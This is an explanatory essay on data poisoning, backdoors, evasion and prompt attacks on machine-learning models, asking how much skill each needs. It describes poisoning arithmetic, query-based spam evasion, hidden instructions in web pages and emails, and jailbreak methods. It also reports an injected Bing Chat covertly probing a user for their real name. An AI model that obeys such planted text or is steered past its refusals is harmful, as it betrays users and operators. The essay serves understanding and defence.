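# Data poisoning and model evasion: why attacks on machine-learning models need little programming skill

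## What the attacks are, and what counts as skill

Machine learning is a way of building software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. The developers of a spam filter, for example, collect many emails, label each one as spam or not, and run a training procedure that finds differences between the two groups. Such software has a weakness that ordinary programs lack. An attacker can change the filter's answers without touching its code, either by adding emails to the collection or by choosing the wording of a new email.

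Attacking a machine-learning model often takes no programming, and since chatbots arrived, many people have said that anyone who can write English can attack an AI system. Whether they are right depends on which attack they mean and what counts as "skill", so both need defining first.

### How developers train a model, and how people then use it

*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes the model at the centre of a machine-learning system as a collection of adjustable numbers called parameters, anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions. Training runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

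The procedure calculates a gradient to find which way to change each parameter. The gradient shows how each small change to a parameter would change the model's error. Somebody adjusting an unfamiliar shower does something similar when they turn one tap slightly and notice whether the water gets warmer, but the gradient covers every parameter at once. The same calculation can show how each small change to a photograph would change the model's output, which makes it useful to an attacker.

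Training does not distinguish the patterns developers want from the ones they don't. If the examples contain a bias or a planted trap, the model learns that too.

After training, developers put the model into use, which engineers call deployment. The parameters usually stay fixed from then on, though some developers keep updating a model while it is in service. A deployed model is also rarely the only part of a system. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car, where one model may analyse video, another may analyse radar, and a human driver may be able to overrule both. An attack that makes the video model misread a stop sign therefore won't necessarily make the car drive past it.

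Language models, the kind behind chatbots, go through the same two phases, with more steps in each. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then train it on a much smaller set of good answers and human ratings, partly so that it refuses harmful requests. In use, the operator (the company running the service) puts instructions before the user's text, and the application may add web pages, emails or documents. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text, which is important for prompt attacks.

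### The attacks in order of time

Data poisoning means changing the data a model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Lohn describes a criminal who worries that a machine-learning antivirus program will catch a new piece of malware. Without breaking into any system, the criminal first releases a harmless program that resembles the malware. If the antivirus program learns from it that such code is safe, the malware may get through later.

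A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a trigger, a chosen word, phrase or pattern, is present. Lohn imagines a manufacturing company whose automatic ordering system learns from past monthly demand how many parts to send to each factory. An attacker alters the records so that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, the system sends half the usual amount of tank oil to Syria the following month. The system orders oil correctly until the large screw order triggers the backdoor, so routine testing could easily miss the problem.

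In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves a trained model unchanged and alters an input so that the model gives the wrong answer. A spammer might attempt evasion by swapping a letter for a similar-looking digit, hoping the filter will no longer recognise the word. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a towered building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8% confidence. After a series of small changes that a person would struggle to spot, the classifier labelled the image a triceratops with 99.9% confidence.

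Prompt attacks also come after training, and are aimed at language models. The term covers two things that people often run together:

- Prompt injection is text that makes a language model set aside its operator's or user's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules on refunds. It is indirect when the text sits in a page, email or file that the model reads. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV, in white letters on a white page, asking any screening software to rank the applicant first. The recruiter never sees it.
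- A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training tells it to refuse. A user whose plain request for something dangerous has failed may try again with the request dressed up as dialogue for a play.

Prompt injection matters more when the language model is part of an agent, meaning it is connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. A hostile email can spoil the summary if the model only summarises an inbox, but if the model can also send mail, the same email might get it to forward the inbox to a stranger.

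### How NIST groups them

The usual reference for these terms is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), the latest cited edition of a taxonomy (AI 100-2) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its main division is between attacks on predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, and attacks on generative AI, which produces text or images. Evasion appears under predictive AI, prompt attacks under generative AI, and poisoning under both. Each half sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, control and knowledge.

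As in ordinary computer security, an attacker may want to stop a system from working, make it give wrong results, or extract private information. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth goal, getting round the limits that the owner has placed on the system's use, which is what jailbreaks do. NIST's terms for prompt attacks differ slightly from the everyday ones. It calls hostile input from the system's own user a "direct prompting attack", of which a jailbreak is one kind, and treats indirect prompt injection as a separate class.

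What the attacker has to control varies more than anything else:

| Attack | When | What the attacker must control | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | Part of the training data | Training data control |
| Backdoor | Planted in training, set off in use | Part of the training data, and later an input | Training data control and testing data control |
| Evasion | After training | The input | Testing data control; query access if black-box |
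| Jailbreak or direct prompt injection | After training | The attacker's own messages to the model | Query access |
| Indirect prompt injection | After training | Something the model will read | Resource control |

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, which falls between the two, the attacker might know the model's design but not its parameters. White-box access matters mostly because it lets an attacker calculate gradients directly. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users already have.

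This scheme does not grade the skill an attack requires. The closest category is knowledge, which refers to knowledge of the particular system. An expert programmer and a novice are both black-box attackers when they face an unfamiliar chatbot.

### Taking "skill" apart

Attacker skill means what an attacker must know or be able to do. It comes in at least four kinds, and a person can have any of them without the others. The first is programming, the ability to write or adapt code. The second is knowledge of machine learning, such as what a gradient is for. The third is knowledge of the target, such as which websites a company collects its training data from or which instructions its chatbot runs under. The fourth is skill with words, including framing, role-play and plausible pretexts, which a novelist or confidence trickster may have more of than a good engineer.

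Access, money, computing power and persistence are also separate from skill, though they are easy to mistake for it because an attack that lacks them also fails. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over the training process, which is a matter of access rather than expertise. The same document describes a way to buy that access. Some publishers distribute training datasets as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Choosing the domains takes some knowledge of the target, but buying them takes only money.

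The triceratops attack, by contrast, needed little money or computing power, because Lohn ran it on a free online computing service using openly published techniques. But it did require someone who understood the technique well enough to run it.

Persistence may be the most deceptive of the four. A user who rewords a refused request two hundred times and succeeds on the last try may have shown no skill of any kind, but still gets the answer. Persistence also makes the usual measure of how well an attack works harder to interpret. This measure, the attack success rate, is successful attempts divided by all attempts, under a stated rule for success, and it depends heavily on that rule. Suppose a tester puts 100 forbidden questions to a chatbot ten times each and gets 60 forbidden answers, spread over 40 of the questions. The rate is 6% if every message counts as an attempt, but 40% if each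 question counts as one attempt with ten tries allowed.

### A scale for grading attackers

People who certify security products have had to grade attackers for a long time, and their method is a useful model. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the handbook for an international certification scheme, asks evaluators to estimate how much an attack demands of the person carrying it out. Its scale of expertise has three main levels:

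- A layman has no particular expertise.
- A proficient person is familiar with the security behaviour of that type of product.
- An expert is familiar with the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, with the classical attacks, and with the techniques and tools for devising new ones.

There is also a "multiple expert" level for attacks whose steps need experts in different fields, such as cryptography and the physical manipulation of hardware.

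Expertise is one of five factors that evaluators score separately. The others are elapsed time, knowledge of the particular target, equipment and the window of opportunity (how much access the attacker needs, and for how long). For example, an attack that takes up to a day scores 0 for time, and one that takes up to two months scores 7. The handbook says these values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting. It also says the factors can partly substitute for one another, so expertise may save time.

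The handbook also points out that the person who uses an attack need not be as skilled as the person who worked it out. It assumes that identifying a weakness produces a step-by-step script for attacking another copy of the same product, and it notes that people sometimes create tools "requiring little expertise" and distribute them freely. If an expert spends a month perfecting a jailbreak and posts it on a forum, a layman can copy it and use it for as long as it works. Anyone who claims that an attack "needs no skill" therefore has to specify whether they mean finding the attack or repeating it.

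The scale fits language models less well in one respect. Its examples of expertise are things like internet protocols and operating systems, and it has no separate category for skill with words. Still, the middle level, "proficient", can be stretched to include it. Somebody who has spent months learning how chatbots respond to pressure is familiar with the security behaviour of that type of product, so it seems fair to call that person proficient even if they have never written a line of code. Evidence that an attack needs no programming therefore isn't automatically evidence that a layman can do it.

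### Where the popular claim comes from

Much of the popular version goes back to August 2023, when IBM published an account of "hypnotizing" five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard, and the smaller mpt-7b and mpt-30b. The researchers told the models, in ordinary English, that they were playing a game they could win by giving the opposite of the right answer. They also told them never to mention the game or let anyone leave, and nested games inside other games to make leaving harder still. According to Axios' *IBM researchers easily trick ChatGPT into hacking*, which first reported the work, one hypnotized chatbot told a user that it was normal for the US tax authority to email asking for a money transfer before paying a refund. ChatGPT also advised a ransomware victim to pay the ransom.

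IBM concluded from this that English had "essentially become a 'programming language' for malware", and that attackers no longer needed languages like Python or JavaScript to create malicious code. The Decoder's *AI chatbots are easy to fool, according to IBM study* reported that hackers need no programming skills to trick AI systems. Gizmodo made much the same point under a heading about English as a language for malware.

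One claim here is that a person can manipulate a model in plain English. The other is that a manipulated model can write malicious code for a person who couldn't write it alone. Either can be true without the other. In one of IBM's scenarios, an attacker plants a hidden command in a bank's chatbot and later uses it to print other customers' transactions. That attack manipulates the model but involves no malware. And a criminal using a model built for crime, with no safety training, might get malware without manipulating the model.

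IBM's evidence for the malware claim is the weaker of the two. ChatGPT refused a direct request for code with a known security hole. The researchers got the code by breaking the flaw into steps, which presumably requires understanding the flaw. In another test, they had the model add a made-up software library to its sample code. An attacker could then publish a real library under that name and wait for developers to install it, but someone would still have to write the library.

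The manipulation claim holds up better, but with large qualifications. Chenta Lee, the IBM researcher behind the work, told Axios that the trick required English plus "a bit of background knowledge" about how developers train these models. Lee was an expert, IBM's chief architect of threat intelligence, so the experiment can show that the method needs no code but not that a layman would have come up with it. IBM marked each model on each scenario as hypnotized, not hypnotized or inconsistent, which is a coarser measure than an attack success rate. The game also lasted only within a conversation, so to reach other people an attacker would have to intercept their connection to the model, work inside the company that runs it, or poison its training data. IBM rated the risk as "currently low".

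The manipulation claim is the one that matters for poisoning, evasion and prompt attacks, and the one to test here. How well language models write malware for beginners is a separate question with its own evidence.

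## How changed data and changed inputs move a model's decisions

Poisoning and evasion can both be described exactly in mathematics. The description helps explain how much skill an attack needs, because it shows which parts an attacker has to calculate and which they can guess. Two spam filters small enough to work through by hand illustrate most of the mathematics.

### Poisoning: choosing what somebody else's model learns

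Suppose a filter scores every email by how much it looks like spam. In training, it sets a threshold midway between the mean score of the legitimate messages and the mean score of the spam. It then flags any email that scores at or above the threshold. If the training data contains three legitimate messages, scoring 1, 2 and 3, and three spam messages, scoring 7, 8 and 9, the means are 2 and 8, so the threshold is 5.

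A spammer wants to get a message scoring 6 past this filter. They add two messages to the training data, each scoring 9 and labelled legitimate. The legitimate mean becomes (1 + 2 + 3 + 9 + 9) / 5 = 4.8, the threshold moves to 6.4, and the spam passes. Adding only one such message would have moved the legitimate mean to 3.75 and the threshold to 5.875, so the filter would still have caught the spam.

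An attacker could plausibly get spam labelled as legitimate, because some email providers train their filters on labels from users. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek used labels from Hotmail volunteers and noted that users may mislabel messages by accident or out of malice.

An attacker who can't influence the labels can still poison this filter. If *k* extra messages, each scoring *s*, end up in the legitimate pile, the threshold rises above 6 whenever *k* × (*s* − 4) is more than 6. Two messages scoring 9 are enough, and so are seven scoring 5. Those seven can be harmless emails that look a little spammy, which honest users label correctly as legitimate. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning, and Lohn's antivirus example is a case of it.

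The training rule also affects how many messages the attack needs. If the filter used medians (the middle score in each pile) instead of means, the two messages scoring 9 would raise the legitimate median only from 2 to 3. The threshold would be 5.5, and the attack would fail. A third message would raise the median to 6 and the threshold to 7, and the attack would succeed.

In each of these cases the spammer picks some data, works out what the filter would learn from it, and checks whether the spam would then pass. Researchers write this as a two-level, or bilevel, problem:

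*Choose poisoned data P to maximise the attacker's gain from the model w\*, where w\* is the model that training produces from the clean data plus P.*

The attacker carries out the outer level, and the victim carries out the inner level by training the model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which the attacker can add only a small fraction of the training set. The attacker's gain can be the model's error on ordinary inputs, if the aim is to make the model useless, or its error on a few chosen inputs. For a backdoor, including one in a language model, the chosen inputs are those that contain the trigger.

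The inner level is a pair of averages in the toy filter but a whole training run in a real model, and every adjustment to a poisoned example changes the result. To use gradients, an attacker has to know how the finished parameters would shift if a poisoned example shifted slightly. Demontis and colleagues calculate this for fairly simple models, but the calculation involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that matrix would have a billion billion entries. In 2019 they still called efficient attacks that degrade a neural network's overall performance an open problem.

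The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes two ways round this difficulty. Attackers can alternate between the two levels, training a model on the poisoned data until it settles, adjusting the poison, and training again. They can also approximate the answer without fully solving the inner problem. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses the same formulation, with a fixed number of poisoned points that the attacker can optimise one at a time, in batches or all together.

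According to *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), even attackers who use gradients often get stuck at a set of poisoned points that no small adjustment improves, although a very different set would work much better. The paper's solution is to decide first what the corrupted model should look like, then pick points that steer training towards it.

All of this takes expertise, and enough computation that experts look for short cuts. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) attributes the appeal of heuristic attacks, which rely on rules of thumb, to the computation needed to solve the two-level problem. A rule of thumb also works against the toy filter. A spammer who has never heard of a two-level problem might guess that spam in the legitimate pile will loosen the filter, and send ten messages to be safe. The attack would work,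 although two messages would have been enough.

### Evasion: getting an input across the line

Evasion happens after training, so the attacker does not have to work out how training would change the model. The attacker only has to find a change to the input that moves it across the decision boundary, the line between one answer and the other.

A second filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights in a message, and flags any total of 2 or more. A spam message scores 5. If the spammer leaves the sales pitch unchanged but adds four harmless words worth −1 each, the total drops to 1 and the message passes.

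Real spam filters have worked by adding up word weights. A naive Bayes filter, which Lowd and Meek described in 2005 as the most popular kind, divides a word's frequency in spam by its frequency in legitimate mail and uses the natural logarithm of the result as the word's weight. A word equally common in both gets 0, and a word about 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail gets −1. Enough words typical of legitimate mail will therefore outweigh any words typical of spam.

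The same reasoning gives a general limit for any linear model, meaning one that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker may change each feature by at most ε, the score can move by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

the allowance per feature times the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker reaches this limit by moving every feature by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Anyone who wants to know how small a change would do can divide the input's distance from the boundary by the same sum. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula of this type that moves each feature by twice that amount, which puts the input as far beyond the boundary as it was short of it.

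Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this limit to explain why changes too small to see can fool an image classifier. The limit on each feature stays the same however many features there are, but the combined effect on the score grows with the number of features. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.1 and the attacker may change each feature by 0.01. With 100 features, the score can move by 0.1. With 100,000 features, about as many as a small photograph has pixels, it can move by 100, even though no pixel changes by more than 0.01.

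Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. In the example with 100,000 features, moving each one up or down at random would typically shift the score by about 0.3. A classifier can therefore handle grainy images but fail when changes of the same size all push the score in one direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction for the model, although people can still read digits altered that much.

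Deep neural networks aren't linear, and researchers dispute how well the explanation applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are close enough to linear for it to apply. If so, an image and its altered version should lie in a range of inputs over which the network behaves linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two did not, and that the network's response was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The limit is therefore exact for a linear spam filter and at best a rough guide for a deep network, although the method that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from it still fools deep networks.

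### Calculating the change

The fast gradient sign method changes an input in one step. The attacker calculates the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, then moves every feature by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the error. The gradient plays the same role as the weights in a linear model.

Later methods repeat the step. In Demontis and colleagues' version, the attacker moves the input a little along the gradient, pulls it back if it exceeds the permitted changes, recalculates the gradient there, and repeats this until further steps hardly help. This usually takes about a hundred rounds. For more complicated models, the attacker also searches from a second starting point in case the first search gets stuck.

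An attacker who can change every feature slightly should change them all, but one who can change only a few should choose those with the largest gradients and change them as much as possible. Spammers are in the second group because each added word makes the message longer, so they would ideally add a few words with very negative weights.

Doing any of this directly requires access to the model's parameters (white-box access) and some understanding of gradients. Published code removes much of the programming but doesn't supply the parameters.

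### Asking the model

A black-box attacker may still get answers from the model. Lowd and Meek measured how much these answers help a spammer who uses a "good word attack", which adds words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also uses weights and a threshold but sets the weights differently. They then worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

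The first experiments assumed a spammer who gets no feedback. Adding random dictionary words to a message backfired, because many spammers were already doing this and such words had become a sign of spam. Adding the most common English words helped, but the spammer needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. When the spammer instead compared two collections of text and chose words that were frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam, the number fell to 112 for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy.

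Those two low figures make the attack look slightly easier for a spammer with no feedback than it is, because they came from different collections of words. With words from Reuters news articles, the attack needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against the other filter. With words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, it needed 149 against the other filter and 257 against naive Bayes. A spammer with no feedback wouldn't know which collection to use.

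To get feedback, the spammer sends test emails to an account behind the filter and sees which ones it blocks. The spammer starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The resulting message barely counts as spam. The spammer then adds candidate words to it one at a time, and any word that gets the message through is a good word. A longer version of the method also compares the good words with one another to find the strongest.

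| Method | Words needed, naive Bayes (test emails) | Words needed, maximum entropy (test emails) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best collection | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Each test needs only a yes-or-no answer, and the spammer doesn't need to know what a gradient is or what kind of filter they face. But the attack takes three thousand test emails, so in practice the spammer needs either a simple program or a lot of patience to send them by hand. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on scale. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test emails a reasonable number for someone with ten million messages to deliver, whereas even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects a thousand accounts.

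### Borrowing another model

When a target model returns no output to the attacker, the attacker can train their own model, called a surrogate, develop an attack against it, and hope that the attack transfers to the target.

Demontis and colleagues tried this with classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and never queried the target. They concluded that most of the classifiers could be attacked with almost no knowledge of the model if the attacker had a small amount of similar data. Simple surrogates trained on only a fifth of the images did about as well.

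Attacks transfer between models because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to have gradients that point in similar directions. If the total size of the change is limited, and the models are roughly linear over that distance, the share of the damage that carries over is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The attacker gets the full effect when the gradients line up, half when they are 60 degrees apart, and none when they are at right angles. For evasion, simpler surrogates usually did better because complicated ones have quirks that the target doesn't share.

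The attacks even worked on random forests, which combine many small decision trees and have no gradient to follow. One tree distinguished 8 from 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack happened to raise that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed that tree's answer.

Transferring an attack from a surrogate model reduces the access an attacker needs much more than the skill, because someone still has to gather data, train the surrogate and run a gradient attack on it.

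### The best attack and one that is good enough

So far, attackers who use the most mathematics have mostly got the same kind of result as the others, but with fewer poisoned messages, fewer added words or smaller changes to each pixel. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined this difference precisely. Their attacker starts with an ideal spam message, and every departure from it makes the message less useful to the attacker. The optimal attack is the message that gets past the filter with the smallest loss of usefulness, while a sufficient attack only has to get past with a loss the attacker will accept.

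An attacker who doesn't know a spam filter's weights may still have one spam message and one legitimate message, and be able to get the filter's verdicts on others. When the features are words that are either present or absent, working out whether each word counts toward or against a spam verdict is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that does it quickly in all cases. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

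If every word change counts equally, though, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can always find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which keeps it manageable. The attacker starts from the legitimate message and treats each way it differs from the ideal spam as a change. They undo any unnecessary changes, then try replacing two changes with a single new one, and stop when neither move produces a message that passes. The guarantee holds because, if a message could pass with fewer than half as many changes, at least one of its changes would have to help it pass more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, and the search would have found that swap.

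Suppose some words are worth −2 each in the filter with a threshold of 2. Adding two of them would lower the spam's score from 5 to 1, so the optimal attack adds two words. The spammer who used words worth −1 each added twice as many words to get the same result.

Lowd and Meek's search did better in tests than their proof guaranteed. Over half the time it found a message within 17% of the minimum cost, and it never exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. The typical number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. These figures exclude runs that could not begin because no exchange of words in the body of the email changed the filter's verdict (16% for one filter and 28% for the other). *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to a wider family of classifiers, again without requiring the attacker to reconstruct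 the boundary.

The proof shows that the attacker has to find out very little, but the search is still an algorithm that experts designed, and a spammer would want a program to run it. A spammer who doesn't mind adding forty words where ten would do can skip the algorithm. They can paste some ordinary prose under the advertisement, send it to their own account, see which folder it lands in, and try again with different text. This takes neither mathematics nor code, though the figures for common English words suggest that the pasted text might have to be very long.

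The gap between the two kinds of attack also depends on how much the attacker may change, and trial and error works best when the limits are loose. If the spammer may add only two words, they have to be the ones worth −2, and a lucky guess is unlikely. Random changes to a photograph that are too small for anyone to notice will nearly always fail, so the attacker needs a gradient or a good substitute for one.

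### What real targets add to the problem

In these equations the attacker changes features, but a real attacker has to change the object those features describe. This is easier with images, because almost any set of pixel values is still an image. Altered malware must still run and do its damage, a spam email must still sell, and a fake bank page must still look like the bank's. When Demontis and colleagues attacked a detector of Android malware, they let the attacker add features to a program but not remove any, to avoid breaking it. Somebody still has to build a working app with the added features, so even a crude attack in that setting may take programming, for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

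Attackers also often lack feedback. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes this problem for network intrusion detectors, which watch a company's traffic for signs of a break-in. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients, its operators don't offer it for queries, and its features depend on one another, so an attacker can't set them freely. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple blind changes that need no knowledge of the model. The paper argues for doing without resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks, so calling those attacks impractical helps its case, but the obstacles it lists are real. A poisoner waits even longer for feedback, which comes only after the victim retrains the model.

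Retraining can also undo an attack. Lowd and Meek added good words to the spam in 5,000 messages and retrained their filters with those messages included. Before retraining, the attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to almost 100%. Afterwards, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had with no attack. This defense depends on retraining faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek said they could only assume and hope would be possible.

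Attackers who calculate gradients are, unsurprisingly, hard to find outside laboratories. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a collaboration between academics and industry, led by Apruzzese, that couldn't identify any. Some may exist undetected, since a successful evader has every reason to keep quiet. The attackers people do find may also be technically skilled. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients as one who tries random neighbouring changes and keeps whichever works best. This attacker doesn't need calculus, but would still need a program to make the changes and test the results.

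## Why language models can be attacked in ordinary language

A spammer who pads an advertisement with harmless words chooses them for the weight a filter gives each one, not for their meaning. Someone attacking a language model can often just write what they want it to do. This can work because of how applications assemble the model's input.

### How three people's words become one sequence

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The page's owner sells watering cans and has written a request at the bottom, in white letters on a white background, for any AI system that summarises the page to recommend them. The model's input will contain the words of three people: the user, the seller, and the developer, who has instructed the assistant to write short, accurate summaries.

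The application fetches the page and extracts its text without the colour of the letters, so the hidden sentence looks like any other. It then arranges the three pieces in order and puts a marker before each to show where it came from. Finally, a program called a tokenizer cuts everything, including the markers, into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model might receive a list of 3,000 numbers, about 20 of which stand for the seller's sentence.

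The model uses this list to calculate how likely every possible token is to come next. The application picks a likely one, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again, until the summary is finished. Every token on the list can affect the calculation, so the developer's request for accuracy and the sentence about watering cans make different continuations more likely. No software checks during this calculation whether the person who wrote a sentence had the right to give instructions. The summary will stick to tomatoes if the model has been trained to disregard instructions in web pages. Otherwise, the last line may recommend a watering can, and the user won't know why.

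Applications built on early models such as GPT-3 often had no markers separating the developer's instruction from the user's text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app that joined the two into a single string. In September 2022, data scientist Riley Goodside got such an app to print a phrase of his choice by telling it to ignore the instruction to translate.

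*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the special tokens that mark each type of message in newer models. Ordinary software decides which text goes behind which marker, so the seller can't simply relabel their page as the developer's instructions. But how a marker affects the model's output depends on training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that if the surrounding software puts hostile text behind a trusted marker by mistake, the model's training gives that text more influence.

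In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the markers affect a model's internal activity. They put identical passages of web text behind different markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity which marker a passage had. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in which the model had reasoned before answering. On average, the probe gave an 85% probability that the reasoning was the model's own. The average was 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's words, so the style of the text affected the result more than the marker did.

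The gardening result comes from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues report similar patterns in other models. They also found that the probe's readings predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about a text's source to 70% where it measured the most. This correlation doesn't prove that the confusion causes the failures, but it would be expected if models recognise a text's source largely by how the text sounds.

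### What a database does differently

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a library's website looks up borrowers by inserting the visitor's text into the middle of a command. A visitor who knows SQL can type a fragment that ends the lookup early and adds a command to list every borrower.

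The standard fix is a parameterised query. The developer gives the database a command with an empty slot for the name, and sends the name separately as a parameter. The database fixes the structure of the command before the name goes in, so nothing in the name can change it. If a visitor types a command instead of a name, the database searches for a borrower whose name matches that text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that they have similar fixes. A database query can hold user input in a separate slot, where it isn't treated as a command, but a language model has no equivalent. Even if a developer puts a marker in front of a web page, the model processes the marker, the page and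 the developer's own instructions in the same calculation. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Blocking known hostile phrases doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only reduce the risk from a language model and limit the damage. His argument is partly a forecast, and he says only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

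Prompt injection takes less skill than SQL injection. An SQL injection has to be valid SQL, so the attacker needs to know some SQL or have a tool that generates it. A prompt injection can be written in English, and a model can usually process it even if the spelling is bad.

### From typed attacks to planted ones

According to IBM, researchers at the company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022. Goodside made it public that September, and the programmer Simon Willison named it prompt injection the next day.

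Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often such attacks succeed. They took 35 sets of application instructions from OpenAI's examples page and put hostile text where the user's text would go. They tried either to make the model print a chosen phrase, which they called goal hijacking, or to make it reveal the developer's instructions, which they called prompt leaking. Against the most vulnerable version of GPT-3, hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time when the chosen phrase was their standard hostile one and 70% when it was harmless. Leaking succeeded 23.6% of the time at best. Hijacking succeeded only 13.8% of the time against the smallest version of GPT-3, perhaps because it was worse at following instructions of any kind.

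From this, Perez and Ribeiro concluded that even "low-aptitude, but sufficiently ill-intentioned agents" could easily exploit GPT-3. But no such people took part in the study; two researchers wrote the hostile texts and built software to combine them in different ways. The results show that simple texts worked, but not how easily a beginner would have found them.

In these tests, the attacker was also the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that an attacker could instead leave instructions where somebody else's model would read them. They called this indirect prompt injection and argued that applications that retrieve documents "blur the line between data and instructions".

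The researchers tested the idea on assistants they had built with GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, which had imitation search, email and memory tools. In one demonstration, a hostile email got the assistant to look through the user's address book and forward the same email to the contacts. They also hid instructions in web pages on their own computers to test Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the browser. Bing Chat blocked some instructions when a user typed them but not when they were in a page.

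One hidden text instructed Bing Chat to find out the user's real name and be persuasive without raising suspicion, but gave no method. Bing Chat asked the user, played by a researcher, about their plans for the next day and then about their job. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their own name. Greshake and colleagues concluded that an attacker may only need to outline a goal, because the model can fill in the steps. They judged that prompt injection takes less technical skill and money than planting a backdoor in a language model, and requires almost no control over the model. Their evidence is demonstrations by security researchers, without success rates, but the comparison with backdoors is hard to dispute because the attacker doesn't have to influence training.

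### Jailbreaks and the conflict between helping and refusing

The single sequence explains prompt injection better than it explains jailbreaks. A user who talks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question may not be contradicting anything earlier in the sequence, because the chatbot learned to refuse such questions in training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why this training fails.

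"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some of these attacks to competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a request that makes them conflict. For example, the attacker can add harmless-looking style rules that forbid the phrases models normally use to refuse. Because the model is trained to follow instructions, it is more likely to obey these rules. Once it has begun an answer without refusing, the most plausible continuation is the rest of the answer.

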